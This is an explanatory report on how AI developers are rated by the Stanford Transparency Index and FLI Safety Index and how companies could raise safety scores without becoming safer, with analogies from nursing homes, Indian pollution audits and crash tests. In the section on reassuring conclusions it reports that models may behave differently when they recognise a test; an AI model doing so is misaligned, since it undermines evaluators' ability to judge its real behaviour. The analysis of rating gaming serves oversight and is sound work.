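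Since the index rates openness, these disclosures count as improvement. Some were modest. For example, several companies stated that they did not use human labour to create training data. Part of the rise may also have come from facts that were already public in 2023 but the researchers had missed. When the team tried an AI agent on the same kind of search in 2025, it found more relevant information than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators per company, and less on an average of 8.

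Roughly 11 points of the 17-point fall in 2025 came from changes in which companies were in the index. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before. The average for the nine companies in the table fell only from about 55 to 49, but big gains at IBM and Writer offset much of the decline elsewhere. The other seven fell by an average of nearly 15 points.

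Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were altered, merged or split. The team made several indicators stricter. For instance, a company used to get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. But other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does.

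The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's results page. Among those that declined, one company said it wasn't an AI developer and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted their own in 2024. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for companies that wrote their own.

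Some of Mistral's 37-point drop may therefore come from not submitting a report. But the six companies also seem less open in general. They averaged 3.5 points on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published its terms of use, while the others averaged 4.6.

None of this explains away the cases where a company stopped publishing something it used to publish:

- In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much data, computing power and energy it had used in training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
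- OpenAI had named Microsoft as its computing provider and no longer did.
- Meta gave the type of chips it trained on but not the number, and released its Llama 4 model without a technical report.
- Mistral's flagship model had been free to download in 2024, but its 2025 flagship was not.

These companies did become less open, mostly by releasing a new model and choosing to say less about it rather than by deleting old information. Because only nine indicators stayed the same, nobody can work out how many of the lost points were due to this and how many to the stricter rules.

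Companies had reasons to prefer secrecy, since describing training data is risky amid copyright lawsuits and competitors can learn from details of computing power and design. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry lists the information as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Google warned that figures on computing power could help others reverse-engineer its models. In terms of the factory model, earning a point had become riskier for these companies.

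### IBM's 95 and the companies in the middle

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM gained 31 points under the same revised indicators that others lost points on, so a high score was still possible. It earned all 34 points for disclosures about how it built its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned at most 3 each. It was the only company to disclose enough on six of the indicators, and it reported spending about $10 million on one of its models. Closely following the team's sample answers helped IBM score points, but its answers contained real information that no other company had released.

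The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models on this basis. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use has much less use for such details. Amazon, however, also sells its models to businesses and scored only 39. IBM may also give up less by being open. Outside estimates suggest that developers disclose the least about training computing power for the models that used the most of it.

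Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, and all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large developers want to avoid a particularly low ranking but gain little from a high one.

The earlier editions fit this explanation. The five companies' scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, from 41 to 60 in 2024, and from 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon, which had come last, moved up and stayed there, while the scores of Meta and OpenAI, which had led, fell. This resembles what happened in New York, where mainly the hospitals named as poor performers acted on the surgery figures.

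Still, the five developers could have similar totals because they face similar lawsuits and competitors. They also don't all disclose the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70.

### How grades moved in the Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded six companies in its first edition in late 2024, seven in July 2025, and eight in December 2025. The July 2026 edition was still the latest on the institute's website in early December 2026.

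| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

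Most of these changes are small. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by scoring 0.02 points below that. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, which may reflect the grading as much as DeepSeek's practices. The experts use their own judgement and the panel's membership changes a little, and either could easily account for a difference of a quarter of a point.

This average also depends on which companies are graded. It fell from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.27 a year later across all companies graded, but rose from 1.40 to 1.47 among the seven companies in both editions.

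Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth between December and July. It had published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and how people might misuse its models, and it had run more safety tests. It also answered FLI's survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai. But the climb overstates Meta's improvement, because xAI, which had been ahead of Meta, fell from fourth to seventh.

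xAI did not return the survey, the first time it had failed to do so since the first edition. Answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where xAI's grade fell from C+ to D over the year. Its grade for governance fell from C− to F, and so did its overall standing on current harms, from D+ to F, after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children. That last fall reflects something that happened in the world, whereas the missing survey mainly left the experts with less to go on.

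The domain grades of the four highest-ranked companies show a pattern that is not visible in their overall grades. The safety frameworks domain covers published policies, while the current harms domain covers outcomes, such as models' safety test results and the damage they have caused.

| July 2025 to July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C to B− | B− to B− |
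| OpenAI | C to C+ | B to C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ to C | C+ to C |
| Meta | D+ to C− | D+ to D− |

All four companies scored higher on policies, but none did on outcomes. This could reflect cosmetic compliance, but there is a more innocent explanation. In 2026 FLI added two indicators to the current harms category, one on serious incidents and one on military use, which gave the experts new reasons to lower scores. Lawsuits over users' suicides had also multiplied, and some of these concern products released well before the frameworks improved. Better policies might take years to reduce incidents.

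### The retreat from pause pledges

According to FLI, the most important change in the frameworks during this period was for the worse. In many of them, developers had promised to halt development if a model showed dangerous capabilities before they had suitable safeguards in place. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists such promises among the common features of developers' policies in its review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

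The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that four leading companies have weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause on its own if necessary. In version 3.0 of its framework, released in February 2026, it promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own. One of FLI's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

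Yet Anthropic's safety framework received a higher grade in July 2026 than a year earlier. The experts praised its detailed definitions and risk levels and its provisions for outside review. A framework can become more thorough in most respects while giving up its strongest promise. The grading had no fixed weights, so each expert had to decide how much losing that promise should count.

Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments weakening in 2025, often without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework set specific limits for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results in tests of hacking ability exceeded the limits in the draft. Developers seldom publish a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is sensibly revising a commitment or backing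 away from it.

There is a serious argument for pausing only if other developers do too. If one careful developer stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from companies that care less about safety, and the pause may achieve little. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they would support a pause that other developers joined. FLI objects that these offers don't define what would start or end a pause. It also argues that if every company may relax its standards when a competitor does, standards will fall everywhere. Both arguments could be right, since a promise that makes little sense for one company could still be worthwhile if every company kept it.

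The retreat also bears on whether a policy adopted for show can end up binding a company. The paint factory's directors, whose pledge cost them a second tank, could have rewritten it before the first tank failed, and four AI developers have now done roughly that. The public has lost some protection if those developers might have paused under their old pledges. If they would never have paused, the old pledges earned undeserved credit and the new frameworks are more honest.

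### What the ratings themselves changed

Researchers can't compare rated and unrated AI developers the way they compared rated and unrated companies when KLD expanded its ratings. FLI selects companies mainly because they have the most capable models, so the unrated ones differ in capability, the most important respect. In 2025 the Stanford team scored six companies that submitted no report but left out others that declined, such as Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies left out are also a poor comparison group because they chose not to take part.

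New laws arrived at the same time as the ratings. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, with penalties due a year later. A California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. FLI itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to these approaching deadlines. It also lists as progress that Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework, but Wan and colleagues connect that change to the EU's code of practice, which names harmful manipulation as a risk developers must address.

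The ratings may have influenced some of those laws. Wan and colleagues say that the EU's transparency requirements drew on the first Transparency Index, and one of the index's leaders helped write the code of practice. Ratings that change companies through laws could matter a great deal, but a study of how companies react to their own scores would miss this effect.

The clearest sign of a direct effect comes from August and September 2025, when the Stanford team sent companies their draft scores and let them respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The companies and indicators stayed the same, and a few weeks is too short for a new law or product to explain much of the rise. But some of the points came from companies correcting the researchers' mistakes or pointing out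 documents the researchers had overlooked, so actual openness increased less than the scores did.

Another example is disclosure of how developers protect their models from theft. An earlier review found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024, although they had promised the US government that they would invest in such security. The 2025 index found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, including some that did so for the index. The two studies covered different groups of companies, and a company that describes its security for the first time may not have improved it.

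A company's statement that a rating changed what it does would be useful evidence, especially if it named the practice and the date. Wan and colleagues report that the 2024 index led companies to set up internal processes for deciding what to disclose. They spent months talking to the companies' staff and were well placed to know, but they have an interest in their index being useful. The statements from Anthropic and Google about trade secrets are more convincing in one respect, because they don't flatter the rater. They show that the companies considered particular indicators and decided that the points weren't worth disclosing the information.

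The next edition of the Safety Index may offer a better test of whether the ratings change what companies do. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tells each company how to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice would take more than that, such as telling xAI to build a substantial safety team, but some is specific enough to check. FLI wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisers, and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive responsible for risk. If those companies make these changes without being legally required to, and companies that received different advice don't, it will be reasonable to give the index some of the credit.

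## How an AI developer could raise its safety score without becoming safer

An AI developer can improve its grade without inventing any figures, because it writes many of the documents that raters read and runs many of the tests they cite. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says in its AI Safety Index that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. The table lists six ways a developer could gain points without becoming correspondingly safer. It labels a way "documented" if somebody has found that a developer's score rose more than it deserved, "partly documented" if there is evidence for some of the steps, and "possible" if there is no known case.

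| Route | Exposed indicators | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Signing pledges and writing policies that don't change practice | Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments, whistleblowing policies | Partly documented |
| Publishing the best of many results | Any test whose result the developer sees first | Documented for a capability ranking, possible for safety |
| Training models for public safety tests | The four sets of benchmarks under current harms | Possible |
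| Drawing reassuring conclusions from inadequate tests | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly documented |
| Controlling what paid outside testers publish | External testing before release | Partly documented |
| Keeping the riskiest models in-house | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Possible |

### Signatures and policies

Cosmetic compliance is easiest where a rater gives credit for a signature or a document. Five of the Safety Index's ten information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation. For these, FLI records whether a company has reported to a G7 scheme, signed the EU's code of practice, signed the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, answered FLI's own survey, and endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban, for now, on developing superintelligence.

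If the experts weighted every indicator in the domain equally, each of these five would make up about 1.7 per cent of the overall grade (a tenth of one domain out of six), and together they would make up about 8 per cent. The actual shares depend on the weights the experts choose. Answering the survey probably raises the grade by more than the survey indicator's own share, because the answers also give the experts evidence about whistleblowing policies and outside tests. A company that answers truthfully has improved its information sharing, but its overall grade also rises, and most readers will take that grade as a measure of safety.

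DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework, but FLI reports that they earned a little credit for safety frameworks by signing commitments, which one expert dismissed as "generic". Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to develop a framework. DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, but the experts also credited them for having dedicated safety teams.

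Companies that do publish a framework can leave out who has the power to stop a release. Google DeepMind got a C for its framework, although FLI could not tell which body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. xAI got a D for a framework with no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold, and one expert called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Because governance is only one of the four indicators in this domain, a company can earn a middling grade by describing risks and safeguards in detail while saying little about who decides on releases.

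The clearest gap between policy and practice concerns whistleblowing, and a rater who read only the policies would have missed it. FLI separately rates how open a company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

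Outsiders have no comparable record of a company's practices before and after it publishes a safety framework. A framework that works should sometimes make the company do things it otherwise wouldn't, such as delay a release or add a safeguard that executives didn't want. If a company's models cross several thresholds and the framework never changes a decision, its compliance is more likely to be cosmetic.

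### The best of 27 results

A developer that sees a test result before the public does can repeat the test and publish only the best result. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by capability, not safety. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating.

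*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had tested ten. A developer could choose which variant to release, and the scores of the others stayed private.

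This helps a developer even if all its variants are equally good. Each score contains random error, because it depends on a limited number of votes. Suppose Meta's 27 variants had been identical and the errors followed a bell curve. Any one variant would have a 97.4 per cent chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true level, where a standard deviation is the typical size of the error. The chance that all 27 would do so is

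0.974²⁷ ≈ 0.49

The best of the 27 variants would score above its true level by 2.0 standard deviations on average, and by more than 1.95 about half the time. The first few variants add the most, since the average gain is already about 0.6 standard deviations with two and 1.5 with ten.

How much this matters depends on the size of the error. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer can still benefit from the error by publishing only the higher score.

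Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing many variants and described it as 50 to 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical reply defending the site, objects that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed and mixed luck with real differences in quality. LMArena put the gain from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. That is enough to pass a close competitor, though the gain should fade as new votes come in.

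LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the public gets the model that earned the score. Llama 4's first score came from a model the public didn't get. Simon Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version Meta had released.

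The operators also said that any developer could test variants privately and that they published scores only for released models. They promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Willison still objected that a developer could enter dozens of models and publish only the winner. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, as the operators were defending their own site and several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

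A developer can't do quite the same with the Safety Index, because its benchmark scores come from outside groups that test available models. It could still run the same public tests on many candidate versions and release the one that scores highest. Testing the released model again on fresh questions would separate luck from improvement, because a lucky score would fall.

### Training for the test

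Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of public benchmarks, which check, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A developer can train its model on the published questions, or on similar ones, until it gives the expected answers. A developer can also train on the questions by accident, because models learn from large amounts of web text that may include them.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on a capability benchmark by training versions of a model on the same amount of data while varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. But many safety benchmarks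 have the same format, so the result may apply fairly well to them. No one appears to have caught a developer training on data like this to raise its score on a safety benchmark.

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' safety benchmark scores with their general capability, and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks of the time closely tracked capability and the computing power used in training. They called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". A more capable model may give fewer false answers, for instance, while also being more useful to someone building a weapon.

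One set of benchmarks in the Safety Index, from the Center for AI Safety, is meant to avoid this problem by testing traits such as honesty under pressure, which FLI describes as only weakly related to capability. A model's rank can change greatly with the choice of benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen model came first of eight on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, with 0.98 out of 1, but its average on the five Center for AI Safety tests it took ranked seventh of eight. Anthropic's Claude came third on HELM Safety and first on the Center for AI Safety tests. A rater looking for companies that trained for a particular test could start with gaps like Qwen's, though this gap doesn't show that Alibaba did so, since the two sets of benchmarks measure different things.

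*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 per cent tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts, and 79 per cent relied mainly on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. A developer can therefore raise its score by fixing whichever failures are easiest to fix.

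Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose estimating the exposure of users as

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

In the sample of real conversations, requests for sexual content made up 5.93 per cent of the total and requests about self-harm 0.05 per cent. Raising the refusal rate by one percentage point would prevent about 120 times as many unwanted answers to requests for sexual content as to requests about self-harm, but a single bad answer about self-harm could do far more damage. If the safety score is a plain average of the refusal rates for each category, a one-point increase in either category raises it by the same amount.

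FLI's experts seem aware of these limits. One described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality", and xAI got an F for current harms even though its HELM Safety average of 0.87 equalled that of Google's Gemini, which got a C. The experts gave more weight to what people had done with xAI's chatbot. A rater could check whether a developer has trained for the test by writing new questions about the same risks and keeping them private. A model that has learned the old questions will do worse on the new ones. If it scores just as well and serious incidents also become rarer, it has probably become safer.

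### Reassuring conclusions

For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, FLI relies on the reports that developers publish with new models. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. It could look thorough by running many tests, even if the results don't support its conclusion.

A developer can publish safety test results without explaining how they support its conclusion, as OpenAI did in its 2025 report on its o3 model. On three of the report's four biology tests, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but concluded that o3 had not crossed that line. It may have been right, since a written test can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. But readers couldn't tell what result would have led OpenAI to a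 different conclusion.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the o3 report with those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Seven of the criteria, including stating what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, went unmet in all three reports. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time, and the developers wrote them before the checklist existed.

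Some omissions made a model look less dangerous. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a multiple-choice virology test. SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the test, later used a harder format, on which o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI's easier format had hidden o3's gain, probably unintentionally, since SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report.

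The result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out what a model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A developer that gives the model poor tools or only one attempt will find less danger. When other researchers repeated a set of hacking tests that Meta had used, better methods raised the score from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says its newer models increasingly do, according to *AI safety*, a news feed from AIAIAI.FYI.

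None of this proves that a developer's conclusion was false or that its grade was too high. Some later reports are better. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD-level scientists on two biology tests. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for helping to make known biological or chemical weapons. It concluded that the model needed the stricter protections, a decision that even uncertain evidence can support.

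A developer can make its conclusions more believable by stating, before testing, what result would lead it to add safeguards. If outsiders then try hard to elicit the model's capabilities and get similar results, the developer's tests were probably sound. If they get much higher scores, the developer's report was too reassuring, whatever the reason.

### Who pays the outside testers

Outside tests are supposed to correct for this, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all use them before releasing a model. FLI asks how independent the testers are, including whether they choose their own methods and can publish what they find. The answers show how much control the developers keep:

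- OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline. Testers need its approval to publish findings from before the release, and it has the final say over what goes into its own report. They can publish freely about tests they run on the released model.
- Google DeepMind also pays its testers. It writes its own summary of their findings and has the final say over what it publishes.
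- Anthropic lets the UK's AI Security Institute publish independently, but reviews the findings first and may redact them.
- Meta did not say what its testers may publish.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that a tester's payment never depends on the result. But a testing company may hope for another contract, and a developer that controls publication can be selective without lying. Suppose it hires five testers, and four find nothing serious but the fifth finds a way round the safeguards. The developer could describe the four reassuring results in detail and mention the fifth in one vague sentence. No such case has come to light, and developers have legitimate reasons to review findings before publication, such as removing instructions for making weapons. The restrictions on publication are well documented, but there is little evidence of how they affect the published results.

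The experts nonetheless placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it used a wide range of outside testers. A developer could raise its score on this indicator by hiring more testers on restrictive terms. None of the nine companies reported commissioning an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests. Such a review might be more informative than another round of testing.

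The most direct check would be to compare the testers' full findings with the developer's summary. Another would be to compare the findings of paid testers with those of testers that have no financial ties to the developer. OpenAI says it has no such ties with METR or the British and American government institutes, apart from giving them free use of its models for testing. If paid testers consistently found fewer problems with the same model and similar access, payment or the choice of testers would be a likely cause.

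### Models the public never sees

FLI's indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only models that a company deploys externally, because companies disclose too little about internal use. But staff may use a new model widely before its release. During that time, someone could steal it, or it could behave unexpectedly with access to the company's systems. OpenAI told FLI that it finished its outside tests only after a period of broad internal use, while Meta reported finishing them before such use.

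A safety grade can also be based on a model that isn't the developer's most capable. In July 2026, FLI assessed Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had described as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. The indicator did not cover Mythos, Anthropic's most capable known model, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had restricted access to it. This wasn't gaming, because FLI chose which model to assess and restricting access to Mythos was probably the safer decision.

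A developer could use this gap by keeping its riskiest model for its own staff and releasing a weaker one, which would be displacement. There is no evidence that any developer has held back a model for the sake of a grade, and security, cost and competition are more plausible reasons to do so. FLI also covers part of the gap elsewhere, with an indicator for how companies monitor models in internal use and three survey questions about it.

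The dates of staff access and testing would help distinguish displacement from real caution. A careful company would test a model for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place before most of its staff could use it. A company that gives hundreds of engineers access in January but starts testing in May, just before the public release, has mainly protected its safety score.

### Why the paperwork can still be worth having

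Raters could also be too suspicious. If they marked companies down for every weakness the companies revealed, the companies would learn to reveal less. Reed and colleagues could not have criticised three developers' tests if the developers had not published them, and outside experts can suggest better methods only if they know which ones a company used. OpenAI's terms for outside testers look restrictive partly because OpenAI described them in more detail than its competitors did.

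A low grade may also mean only that the rater had little information. FLI admits that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. There were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, but there was also very little public information about them. Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary policies because they expect the government to set the rules.

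A test score can be misleadingly low. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on a multiple-choice test of social bias, worse than guessing would. The scoring required an exact match, so Gemini probably answered in the wrong format. Its published average appears to leave that test out. A company that explains such a result may deserve a higher grade without having become any safer.

A policy that a company wrote to raise its score can also become harder to ignore. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met their obligations under their safety frameworks, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because an auditor can't easily find a company in breach of an unclear promise. Developers can also weaken a promise before an audit, and four have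 already weakened their pledges to pause. But a developer that has named a specific test result and a specific safeguard will have to follow through, publicly change the text, or explain the breach to an auditor.

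## How raters can make gaming harder

A rater that suspects gaming can take its data from a source the company doesn't control, send in auditors, change the test, or change how it turns results into a score. In the factory model, most of these remedies work by making gaming more expensive. Each has drawbacks, and some need legal powers that few raters have.

### Staffing figures from payroll records

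American nursing homes used to report their own staffing on a form that covered the two weeks before an inspection, and those figures could raise a home's star rating. A 2010 law required CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, to collect staff hours from payroll records instead, and CMS began using them in the ratings in April 2018. A home can't inflate these hours as easily, because an auditor can compare them with what it paid its staff.

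Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News analysed the new data that July. Seven in ten homes had lower staffing than under the old method, with an average decrease of 12 per cent. The payroll data were also daily and showed 11 per cent fewer nurses and 8 per cent fewer aides at weekends. In a 2019 study, Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski found that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards.

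Not all of the 12 per cent was misreporting. A home that brought in extra nurses before an expected inspection could have filled in the old form truthfully, and the payroll system leaves out meal breaks. The new data cover only hours worked, not the care residents receive. Homes still report falls themselves and leave out many of them. The switch to payroll data took eight years and an act of Congress.

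### Auditors the factory can't choose

When there is no second record to check a company's report against, someone has to inspect in person. The company usually hires and pays that inspector and can choose a different one the next year, so the inspector may have a reason to be lenient.

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state's pollution board. Factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

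Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and about half of them, picked at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
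- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reports with back-checks in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

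| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them under the new rules. The drop in false reports therefore came from the rules rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

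Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Accurate reports probably changed what factories did mainly where the board was likely to act on them. The board seldom took severe action against a factory slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 per cent of the time.

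In the simplest version of the factory model, checks reduce gaming but don't increase improvement. Gujarat's factories did improve, perhaps because either a false report or a cleaner plant had been enough to satisfy the pollution board, and checks made false reports harder to use.

The size of the fall is uncertain. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues tested the rules as a package, so they can't say which one mattered most, though reported pollution jumped just when pay for accuracy began. They put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. They also noted that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

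The design also relied on a regulator that could shut down a factory for refusing an audit. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists the regulator's involvement from the start among the reasons the findings were useful. A private rater has no such partner unless a government agrees to take part.

### The untested side of the car

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, as when a car clips a tree. Manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

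IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good ratings. On the results, one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue visibly differed from one side to the other. Two other models looked symmetrical but were much weaker on the passenger's side, so a visual inspection would have missed the problem.

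This wasn't purely gaming, because drivers were safer and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them fix more cars sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who sees a "good" rating probably doesn't think it applies to only one seat.

An older IIHS test, in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits the barrier, had not led to the same gap between the two sides of the car. When engineers checked two of the SUVs, both did well on either side. IIHS's explanation is that many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so the tests together cover both sides.

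IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and soon made the result a condition of its top award. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The two rounds didn't test the same seven models, so they don't measure how much any one car improved. Still, manufacturers were evidently able to protect passengers once the award depended on it.

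### Indicators nobody knows in advance

IIHS announced its new test, so manufacturers knew what to strengthen next. It could instead have tossed a coin before each crash to decide which side to hit. A manufacturer that strengthened only the driver's side would then have had an even chance of a bad grade, and the institute would have paid for one crash per model instead of two. But two identical cars could have received different grades depending on the toss.

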